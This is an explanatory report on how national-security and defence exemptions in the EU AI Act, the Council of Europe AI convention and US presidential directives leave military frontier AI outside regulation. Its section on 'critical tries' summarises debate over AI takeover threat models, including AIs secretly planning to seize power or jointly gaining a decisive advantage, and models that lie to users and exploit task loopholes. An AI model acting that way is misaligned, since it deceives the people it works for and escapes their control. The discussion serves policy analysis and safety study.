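# National-security exemptions in AI regulation and the military AI they leave out

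## What does it mean to exempt military AI, and why does the number of attempts matter?

AI laws mostly cover civilian AI. They put duties on the companies that build it and on the businesses and public bodies that use it, but they tend not to cover armies, defence ministries or intelligence services. A national-security exemption is a clause that puts military, defence or intelligence activity outside a law that would otherwise apply. Such clauses are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules outside the biggest AI powers, found comparable exemptions across its sample. The survey also left defence out of its own count, because governments often don't publish their military AI rules and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from no rule.

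Exempting military AI matters to the people it watches or targets, and it may matter to everyone else too. Some researchers think the first AI able to overpower humanity has to be under control when it is switched on, because nobody would get a chance to fix a failure. If they are right, it makes no difference whether a company or an army runs that AI, and a law that limits only companies would not stop an army's attempt.

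### From training run to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Some legislators define the category by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

Building such a model starts with pre-training. Engineers run a vast body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, on thousands of specialised chips, while an automatic process adjusts the weights until the network predicts the data well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman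 AI. One of their worries is that nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in a new situation, because nobody codes its behaviour by hand.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use and usually takes far less compute. A company might fine-tune its model to refuse dangerous requests or to navigate one firm's software.

Developers often use a frontier model internally before any customer has access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it run code or launch training runs that no outside customer could launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026)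 reports that companies increasingly use their highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. If the developer later releases the model, the release can be gradual, gated or, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes, hosted, which means that customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

Most civilian AI rules start to apply when a model is released. Kwon and Casper trace this to product law, where a maker's duties begin when the product enters a market. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and both require a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party. Both laws also require large developers to assess the risks of "extensive" internal use, a term neither law defines, and to send the state confidential summaries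 every quarter. In the EU, a developer must provide its most detailed model reports when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal deployment as well, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats that as an open question. Pre-training is regulated least. New York, for instance, requires large developers to register before they start developing, so the state learns who is building models but not what they are building.

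Regulators see the least of the steps where a model gains most of its abilities, even when the builder is an ordinary company with no state secrets.

### Three ways to miss an army's model

Suppose a company trains a model and calls it Heron. In spring it sells Heron to the public as a chatbot and coding assistant, files its reports, and deals with whatever users and outside researchers discover. In autumn an army buys a licence and uses Heron to sort intelligence and plan strikes.

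The simplest way for a law to exempt military AI is to exclude it expressly. Under *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that lawmakers adopted with the Act, a system from the civilian market falls outside the rules when someone uses it for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not they modify it. Heron is the same model in autumn as in spring, but its purpose has changed, and under this kind of clause the purpose decides whether the law applies. The exclusion covers a private contractor running Heron for the army just as it covers a soldier. Civilian sales stay under the Act throughout.

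Now the army copies Heron's weights into its own datacentre and keeps training them on secret data until the result is far stronger than anything on sale. Even if the country's AI law has no defence clause, it doesn't cover the new Heron if its duties fall only on companies that place AI products on a market, because the army isn't a company and is selling nothing. Nobody has to decide to leave the army out, since the gap comes from the law's definitions. A real bill has a similar gap. Members of the US Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025 that would ban non-compliant deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper worried that under this wording a company could run a powerful system in-house for years. A ministry that trains a system for its own use would be in much the same position.

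Even if legislators struck out the exclusion and extended the law to ministries, public datacentres and own use, a regulator would still have to learn that the army's Heron exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that civilian regulators already face. An agency needs facts about a model's compute and uses to show that it has jurisdiction, but it can't demand those facts until it has shown jurisdiction. With companies, the facts sometimes come out because an employee talks or the model eventually goes on sale. When a model is classified, staff who talk risk prosecution, and the model may never go on sale. A paper from SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, links the strong pull towards secrecy in military AI to two features of the technology: developers often can't tell how their own models work, and the possible effect on warfare is large.

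A parliament can delete an exclusion with one amendment and redraft a definition with a few more. Secrecy is harder to fix. It will remain after both changes unless someone with a security clearance, some technical skill and a degree of independence gets on-site access.

### Why governments leave defence out

Governments have reasons for these exemptions, some of them good. The first reason EU lawmakers gave was sovereignty. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so a common regulation on it would intrude on their authority. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights body with many more members, faced an even stricter limit when it drafted its own AI convention. Its founding Statute excludes national defence from its remit altogether, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

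Military necessity is another reason. The EU recital refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work, and it is easy to see the point: a commander under attack can't wait for a conformity assessment. Secrecy overlaps with this. A public file on what a targeting system can do is a gift to whoever wants to defeat it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, counts the protection of advanced defence capabilities among the justifications for the EU's exclusion. (It also thinks the exclusion makes separate norms for military AI more urgent.)

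Another argument for exempting military AI is that armies already have their own law. The EU's lawmakers called public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's drafters similarly said that exempt work must still respect international law, and that national security work that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

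This argument is strong for weapons, because the law of war regulates extensively whom a soldier may target and with what. The argument is much weaker for a training run. Rules on lethal force give no test for whether a model is safe to train further, and human-rights law protects people much better from what a state does to them on purpose than from an experiment the state loses control of. A reason to keep civilian regulators away from a missile's guidance system doesn't automatically justify keeping everyone away from a 10^26-operation training run, but the usual exemption doesn't distinguish between them.

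### Attempts that nobody can take back

A critical attempt is the training or use of an AI powerful enough that a failure to control it cannot be corrected afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has made the best-known case for worrying about such attempts. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) is his fullest recent statement of it. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

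One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. NASA's engineers knew that they could never repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander to correct the error. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence that turned against its makers would deliberately take away humanity's ability to correct its mistake.

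He argues, roughly, that any theory of how to control a dangerous AI has to come from experiments that don't kill everyone when they fail, which means experiments on weaker AIs. A weaker AI that reasons well will conclude that it can't win a fight with humanity, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI that could win would behave. At some point developers have to move from the safe conditions to the lethal ones. He thinks this step is far bigger than the one from NASA's test chambers to space, where probes still failed even though physicists understood the conditions very well.

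Scher and colleagues add evidence from current systems. As of late 2025, developers had tried hard but had not managed to stop their models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in tasks and obeying prompts that bypass their safeguards. If these easier problems remain unsolved, the prospects for solving the harder ones look poor.

Many people who take AI risk seriously doubt the conclusion. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the idea of a first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. A single AI might never have this advantage if the rest of the world, including its other AIs, stays strong enough to resist, and he thinks this is worth working for. It is harder to prevent a group of AIs from having the advantage together, and harder still to rule out many of them grabbing power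 at around the same time without any agreement. Armies are part of his reasoning here, since a country facing an AI-run military may want one of its own, and power then passes step by step to the AIs.

Carlsmith also argues that irreversibility alone doesn't settle much. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People landed on the moon on the first try after learning enough in cheaper, safer settings. Developers might likewise learn from catching a weaker AI attempting a takeover. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (giving AIs the goals people intend), has similarly argued that people will learn a lot from experiments before the critical try.

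Yudkowsky replies that he never denied the value of experiments. The two sides are closer on the logic than their tone suggests, and they disagree about how much of what people learn from weak AIs will still hold for strong ones. His historical cases don't measure this. They show that serious, well-funded engineers often fail when they can't retry, which is a good reason to distrust confidence, but a fair sample would also include successes such as the moon landing. One commenter on his post pointed out that both sides in a war get a single attempt, and one of them usually wins.

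How much the number of attempts matters also depends on how alignment fails. Another commenter noted that an AI that secretly plans to seize power makes the attempt critical, whereas one that merely cheats on its tasks may leave time for repair. Researchers' opinions vary. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey measured impressions and is old by this field's standards, but it is enough reason to care about the number of attempts.

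### Fewer attempts, or one

The phrase "first critical try" can mislead, because passing that test doesn't end the danger. Carlsmith notes that the builders of one AI with a decisive advantage might go on to build a stronger one, which would be a new test. Other developers may be building their own at the same time. Each attempt could bring an irreversible mistake, so the chance that at least one goes wrong rises with the number of attempts, though how fast depends on how much they have in common. Competition also makes each attempt riskier, since a developer who expects a rival to finish next month has little reason to spend that month on checks.

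Stopping only some developers may therefore achieve very little. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives at stake, because the rest would reach the same outcome slightly later. He says a ban has to work everywhere, since datacentres in Iceland could produce the same superintelligence if they alone stayed legal. He was writing about countries, but the reasoning applies just as well to a legal category inside one country, such as military AI.

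A consolidation regime limits frontier AI development to one project or a few supervised ones. *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research nonprofit Forethought, sketches one version. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Several governments would fund a joint project, with the United States holding 52% of the votes, and agree to ban frontier training outside it. Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. This is meant to give the project room to slow down or pause at dangerous moments and to make the model weights easier to protect from theft. MIRI's stricter proposal aims to prevent any critical attempts for now, perhaps for decades. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, require approval and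 monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and keep any large cluster of AI chips in monitored facilities.

Consolidation also has risks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that a single Western project would be a bad idea because it would concentrate too much power. The international proposal's author has also become more hesitant, partly because they now think ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. And one badly run project could be more dangerous than three careful ones, so the number of attempts is only one factor in the risk.

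Even a well-designed regime could have the same gaps that let the army's Heron through. If its law binds companies and repeats the usual national-security exemption, the public's Heron has to stay within the compute limit while the army's can keep growing. A protected channel is frontier development that may continue because an exemption keeps the regulator out.

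## What do the EU AI Act and similar laws leave out?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems, the products that people use. It bans a few practices and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for police work and recruitment. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems.

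The Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security work clearly covers AI systems. Lawyers can argue either way about whether it also covers a powerful model that a ministry trains for itself or a company trains only for defence. This ambiguity is important because those models matter most to anyone worried about dangerous attempts to build very powerful AI.

### Three clauses in one paragraph

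Article 2 defines what the Act covers, and its third paragraph, Article 2(3), contains three separate clauses.

The first exclusion might be called the competence clause. The Act doesn't apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state has entrusted with the work. A government can therefore give an intelligence task to a contractor and still invoke the clause. It doesn't distinguish models from systems. Its weakness is that it's vague about what a state's national-security powers cover, so its reach depends on how broadly judges interpret "national security".

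The systems clause exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, including the supplier's own use. The exemption applies whether or not the system has been modified, and regardless of who places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

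Because of the words "where and in so far", the Act can cover some uses of a product and exclude others. Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition tool to an army and to a city police force. Under Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, the Act covers the tool because one of its purposes is civilian, so the company has to make it comply. The Act still doesn't apply to the army's own use. If the company sold the tool only to armies, the Act wouldn't cover it at all. The word "exclusively" therefore limits the exclusion, though it also gives companies a reason to put military features that would be hard to make comply in a separate product.

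The limit is weak because the purposes it refers to are loosely defined. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-liberties group, pointed out in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that the EU treaties don't define "military purposes" either. It asked whether soldiers who scan faces on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be doing so for military purposes. The final text leaves this unclear.

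The output clause exempts AI systems abroad when their output serves only military, defence or national security purposes in the EU. Normally the Act covers a foreign provider when somebody uses its system's output in the EU. Lawmakers wanted this rule because a European company could otherwise avoid the Act by hiring a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system and send back the results. Under the exemption, an American firm could analyse satellite images in Virginia and send target lists to a European general staff, and the Act would not apply to its software.

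No part of the Act, including its bans, applies to a system that fits one of these clauses. ECNL warned that governments could bring back prohibited kinds of AI simply by reserving them for national security.

### How the clause grew

The exclusion was much shorter in the European Commission's original proposal, which left out AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia added national security in a compromise text it circulated while holding the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. ECNL asked whether that draft would exempt a private company that built military AI without a government order. The negotiators settled the clause in the last stage of the talks, and its words "regardless of the type of entity" cover such companies.

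Member states had already proposed an almost identical national-security clause in 2021 for a regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, according to the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a Verfassungsblog essay.

The drafts also explain the gap between systems and models. In 2021 the draft AI Act contained no rules on general-purpose models, and every exclusion in the Slovenian text, including those for research, mentioned only "AI systems". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) recounts that lawmakers, surprised by the arrival of powerful language models in late 2022, added the chapter on general-purpose models under pressure.

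Lawmakers then updated two of the exclusions to cover "AI systems or AI models". Article 2(6) concerns scientific research, and Article 2(8) concerns research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The military clause still mentions only AI systems. Courts often presume that lawmakers who use different words in neighbouring paragraphs mean different things, and on that presumption the military clause does not exclude models from the Act. It is also quite possible that nobody noticed the difference. The negotiators were in a hurry, and the article *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* documents many tensions and contradictions in the rules they added.

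### Why the word "systems" matters

An AI system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. In a public consultation on its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) repeated the Act's explanation that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Hermanns and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system, and GPT-4, the model it used in 2024. They add that the distinction is controversial, partly because the Act never defines "AI model". In practice, little needs to be added to a model to make it a system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act notes that AI agents will typically count as systems because they usually have some kind of interface.

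The distinction determines which duties apply. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Of the duties in the Act, these come closest to addressing the danger of losing control of a frontier model, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

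The case for excluding a defence model is that a model is a component of the system around it, so a law that leaves out a targeting system should also leave out the model inside it. The competence clause also isn't limited to systems, and it would be bizarre to let a ministry keep its whole intelligence system secret while requiring a public summary of the data behind it. The case for coverage relies on the text and on the principle that courts must interpret security exceptions to EU law strictly, which Vogiatzoglou traces to several judgments.

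The European Commission's question-and-answer page does little to settle whether the exemption extends to models. It describes the duties on models, then adds that the rules don't apply to "KI-Systeme" (AI systems) that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. "The rules" seems to include the model duties just mentioned, which would make models exempt too, but the exemption mentions only "systems", which could mean that models are still covered.

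### Three defence models

Suppose a defence ministry buys chips, trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and runs it only in its own datacentre. The Act's definition of "provider" includes public authorities, but a provider of a model is someone who places it on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that keeps its model to itself doesn't supply it to anyone, so on the ordinary meaning of the words it has no duties, even without the military exclusion.

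Less ordinary readings could bring the ministry back within scope. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list using a model for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU as an example of placing it on the market. An intelligence service that chose surveillance targets with its model would fit that description fairly well. The guidelines' definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" contain no exception for defence. *Recital 97* exempts purely internal uses that don't affect anyone's rights, but it says models with systemic risk "should always be subject to" the relevant duties.

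Under the same recital, a developer also counts as having placed its own model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers this the more persuasive reason to think the Act covers models that AI companies use only in-house. The argument seems to work for a ministry too, since a system can be put into service for the developer's own use.

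The argument that launching a ministry's military AI system triggers the Act's duties on the model inside it probably fails. The Act doesn't apply to the system, so it would be strange if launching it triggered other duties under the same Act. The recital behind the argument assumes that the model duties apply in addition to duties on the system, and here the system has none. Recitals are also weak support for a new obligation, because EU judges use them to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. Only the Commission can enforce the model duties, so it would have to demand a member state's defence files in the one field that the treaties reserve for member states. The ministry's model is therefore very likely exempt, more because it isn't placed on the market than because of the military exclusion.

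If a company trains a model only for a ministry, the text of the EU AI Act suggests that the model is covered, because selling it counts as supplying it commercially, even to a single customer. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Read literally, the Act would require the company to notify the Commission about the model's training compute and publish a summary of training data that may be secret.

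The company could argue in several ways that it doesn't have a model provider's obligations. It could sell a finished intelligence tool instead of a bare model, so that the systems clause covers the tool. This is risky because, under *Recital 97*, a model still counts as placed on the market when its maker builds it into its own system. The company could also write the contract so that the ministry commissions the model. The guidelines treat a client as the provider if it commissions a model and then places it on the market. A ministry that never markets its model wouldn't meet the second condition, so there might be no provider at all.

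The company's best argument is probably the competence clause, since the state has entrusted the company with a national security task. The strength of that argument depends on a 2020 judgment about private companies and national security, discussed below. The question is open, so a cautious company would get its ministry's position in writing before it started training.

These questions arise only when the customer is European, so they don't apply to a model that an American company trains for the Pentagon and never supplies in the EU.

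*An army fine-tunes a public model.* Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary chatbot model from the previous section, used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it. The developer has placed Heron on the EU market and keeps its duties. An army then copies the weights and trains them further. Under the Commission's test, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, so the army could use up to 10^26 operations without becoming a provider. If the army couldn't find out or estimate Heron's original compute, the limit would drop to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24.

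The Commission set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute because it expects modifications on that scale to change a model significantly, and it concedes that few modifications may reach it at present. If the army exceeded the threshold, whether it became a provider would depend on whether it had placed anything on the market, as it would for a ministry that built its own model. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new data, unless the original model carries systemic risk. Heron does, so the army would take on the full set of risk duties if it became a provider.

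The answer changes if Heron's developer does the extra training for the army. The Commission treats all later development by the original provider as part of one model's lifecycle, which begins with the main pre-training run. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce those risks throughout that lifecycle. On paper, a secret training run could therefore be part of a regulated model's lifecycle if the developer ran it, but create no duties for anyone if the army did. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may decide who counts as the modifier. If the army kept the weights itself, as it would want to for security reasons anyway, its training would also be less likely to fall under the Act.

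### The research exclusions

Even without a military clause, Article 2(8) would exclude a lot of defence work from the Act. It exempts research, testing and development on systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that plans to market its model can still have obligations before training is complete, because the two-week notification requirement applies as soon as the company can foresee that the model will pass 10^25 operations. A ministry that never intends to market its model has no such deadline.

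The exemption in Article 2(6) doesn't end when a system reaches the market, but it covers only AI "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which also treats scientific research more leniently than research aimed at products. Under that law, scientific research on a chemical means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production.

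By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the failure, but not a very large training run meant to produce a stronger model, whether a company or a defence laboratory ran it. The analogy is one lawyer's proposal and is not binding. If courts accepted it, a defence ministry couldn't use Article 2(6) to exempt a frontier model it wanted for operations, although it could still rely on the Act's other exemptions.

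### When the army's system comes home

Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a military system comes within the Act when somebody uses it for civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security purposes, even temporarily. Whoever uses it this way has to make sure that it complies. A police force that borrows a surveillance system from the army therefore becomes responsible for the system's compliance, though it didn't build the system and may not have clearance to read the documentation.

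Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that such a system would usually count as high-risk. It would then need to meet all the high-risk requirements and carry the CE mark, the label a maker uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. They find little to guarantee that this will happen. The timing is also in doubt, since the law firm DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, now calls August 2026 the "original" date for many of the high-risk duties.

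Critics think that checking a military system when it moves to civilian use is too late. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the models. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military systems keep changing, so a single assessment would soon be out of date. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that such systems are developed without rules, because he considers procurement contracts, certification and operational standards "de facto mandatory" for defence suppliers. Both sides can be right, since a standard that makes a system reliable for military use doesn't test whether it treats suspects fairly.

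No EU body tracks these military AI systems. The European Defence Fund has paid for AI projects such as FaRADAI (€18 million), which develops adaptive AI for military settings where data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The firms involved include HENSOLDT and Indra, which also make dual-use products. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund's role is limited to research and development. According to Gambula, sovereignty prevents central oversight, so the final decision stays with each member state.

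The rule for models is simpler. If a ministry licensed a model it had built itself to civilian firms, it would be placing the model on the market for the first time, and the duties for models would start then. Those duties would help the firms and their customers, but they would come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake during training or the first military use.

### The 2020 judgment

The most serious legal objection to the exclusion comes from a challenge by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, to rules requiring telecom companies to store and process customers' phone and internet records for security purposes. Governments replied that national security was their responsibility alone. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop applying merely because a state is acting to protect national security.

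Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity. Once a state puts obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply and the Court can review the state's actions. The AI Act's clause, by contrast, applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou concludes that the clause arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which is part of the EU's primary law and so ranks above the Act.

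Constantino and van der Linden draw a more modest conclusion from the same judgment, that the treaties did not require lawmakers to exempt AI for national security or defence. This is easier to defend because the 2020 case concerned states trying to remove telecom companies from EU legislation that already covered them. With the AI Act, lawmakers were deciding how far a new law should extend, and a ruling that stops states from escaping an existing law doesn't oblige lawmakers to write a wider one. The judgment would still matter a good deal for the competence clause, whose meaning depends entirely on how the Court defines national security. If the Court kept to its 2020 reasoning, a ministry working alone would keep its exemption, while a private developer training a model under contract would have a much weaker claim to one.

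The Court also tried to distinguish national security from public security, a wider field in which EU law does apply. National security covers protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Threats to it differ from threats to public security in their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. Vogiatzoglou finds this distinction hard to apply, particularly in advance. A developer that puts an AI system on the market can't know whether its customer will face a specific, serious threat or ordinary crime.

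Data protection law stays in place whatever happens to the AI Act's clause. The EU's data protection rules also have a national security exception, but the Court's limits apply to it. The rules can still apply if an intelligence service trains a system on personal data that private internet companies first collected. They govern only what happens to people's data.

### Does the exemption matter in practice?

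ECNL mainly objected that the member states had misdescribed the law they were exempting themselves from. The AI Act sets minimum standards for products and doesn't regulate security policy. The standards are mostly that products should be accurate, robust and secure and do what their makers claim. ECNL saw no reason to require less in the most sensitive places. Seven other organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, endorsed its paper.

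ECNL also argued that nobody can define a national security product in advance, because intelligence agencies and police increasingly work together, and because a developer won't build one tool for a drug investigation and another for a bomb threat. It cited Pegasus, spyware that its maker NSO nominally sold for national security. Some governments allegedly used it for law enforcement, and the abuse violated human rights on a massive scale. Lawmakers rejected ECNL's proposals to tie the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and to make any national security exemption subject to EU law.

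*Automating Authority*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and borders, describes the exclusion as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and lobbying. It found that police bodies had worked out of public view to weaken the Act's safeguards, and that French officials played a key role in weakening the text in talks among governments. Its evidence mostly concerns police exceptions, which are separate from the military clause. But it also lists the scope of the national security exemption among the points where the Act conflicts with existing EU law, and Statewatch expects a lot of litigation.

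Member states defend the exemption on grounds of sovereignty and the operational needs of security work, but their case also depends on the factual claim that national rules already do the job. The Netherlands offers some support. According to Constantino and van der Linden, the Dutch intelligence act of 2017 requires the civilian intelligence service to ensure that its data are accurate and complete and that its algorithmic models are trustworthy. They note that this resembles the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy, so a second layer of rules might add little. They also ask about states with a record of questionable intelligence work. The argument fails for those states, yet the Act left every country with whatever rules it had.

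Vogiatzoglou shares many of the critics' worries but doubts that the exemption will change much, and suspects that it may serve "more as a power play". Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI themselves, so they buy it from firms that also sell to police forces and private customers. A supplier that used the exemption would have to maintain one version that meets the Act and another that doesn't. Since the Act's requirements are basic and already have many exceptions for law enforcement, the second version may not be worth its cost.

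That argument is convincing for cameras, translation software and most databases, but much less so for frontier models. A ministry that commissions its own large model, or keeps training a copy of a public one, does so for the secret data and extra abilities, so it wants a separate version anyway. Complying with the Act would cost very little compared with the training run and would hardly influence the decision. In such a case, the exemption removes only the Commission's right to ask questions, and even that right was doubtful for a model that never reached the market.

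### The same gap elsewhere

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also allows an exemption for national security. A December 2023 draft would have exempted AI only where it protected "essential" national security interests, and Constantino and van der Linden mention an earlier option that would have let each party choose for itself. The final treaty dropped the word "essential". Its Article 3 lets a party exclude activities that protect its national security interests, provided that the party respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence altogether.

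The treaty's exemption covers activities throughout an AI system's life, from development to use, so it avoids the EU's puzzle about components and finished products. Vogiatzoglou considers the national security part particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, has no general exclusion of this kind. States that join both treaties remain liable under the older one if their AI violates someone's rights. Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the AI convention, so its wording has an audience well beyond Europe. UN work on AI has mostly been done under mandates that cover only civilian AI.

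A defence exemption also matters less where the rules around it are weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveyed twenty jurisdictions in 2026 and found that only 22% of their provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In most of them, then, applying the civilian rules to the armed forces would change little for an army that trains a frontier model, because a company training the same model does not have to evaluate it either.

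None of the twenty countries hosted a frontier developer as of July 2026. The survey defined frontier developers using the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law, and it estimated that the leading French and Canadian companies, Mistral and Cohere, fall below it. Hardly anyone in Europe is in a position to use the EU's exclusion for frontier training, so it has little direct effect there today. It would matter more if a European government commissioned a model on that scale, or if countries that host frontier developers copied the wording.

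## What do US presidential directives leave out?

The United States hosts most of the companies that train frontier models, so its exclusions matter more than Europe's for counting dangerous attempts. Much of its federal AI policy comes from the president through executive orders and national security memoranda, which are written instructions to federal agencies. These directives can bind a private company only where an existing law gives the government power over it, and new presidents can cancel them on their first day in office.

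US presidents have covered civilian AI and national security AI in separate documents and put different officials in charge of each. No president has written a single exclusion as broad as the EU's.

### Biden's order and its companion

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its toughest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a "dual-use foundation model", or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, who held the weights, how it protected them and what its safety tests had found. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

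Unlike most civilian AI rules, this one applied while a training run was still being planned. But it required companies to report models, so as worded, it did not require an agency that trained a model in its own datacentre to report anything.

The order dealt with the government's own AI separately. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, to write guidance on how agencies use AI. It left national security systems to a different document, which the president's advisers had 270 days to draft.

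That document became National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed in October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside the civilian standards agency NIST, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. An accompanying public framework banned some national security uses outright, such as taking humans out of a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. The memorandum also had a classified annex. The national security track had real rules, many of them public, but the agencies applied them to themselves.

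President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the reporting duty ended with it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that hindered American AI leadership. Michael Klare, in the *Arms Control Today* article *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), describes the early policy as giving technology firms "a relatively free hand".

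Trump left Memorandum 25 in place for another sixteen months, during which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies worked under more detailed presidential rules on AI than any private developer did.

### What counts as a national security system

Executive Order 14179 also required OMB to rewrite its guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB issued the new guidance, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact, roughly, when its output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system. The Biden administration's version had the same exclusion.

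Federal law defines a national security system mainly by its function. An information system qualifies if it involves intelligence work, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. A system that is critical to a military or intelligence mission also qualifies, though routine business software such as payroll doesn't count on that basis. So does any system that the agency must protect as classified at all times. The definition applies whether the agency or a contractor runs the system.

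So whether M-25-21 applies depends on more than which agency uses the AI. It would probably apply if the army used the imaginary Heron to decide which employees to dismiss, but it wouldn't apply if an intelligence agency used Heron to choose whom to watch. The rule about classified systems would very likely exclude a model that an agency trained on a classified cluster, whatever its purpose.

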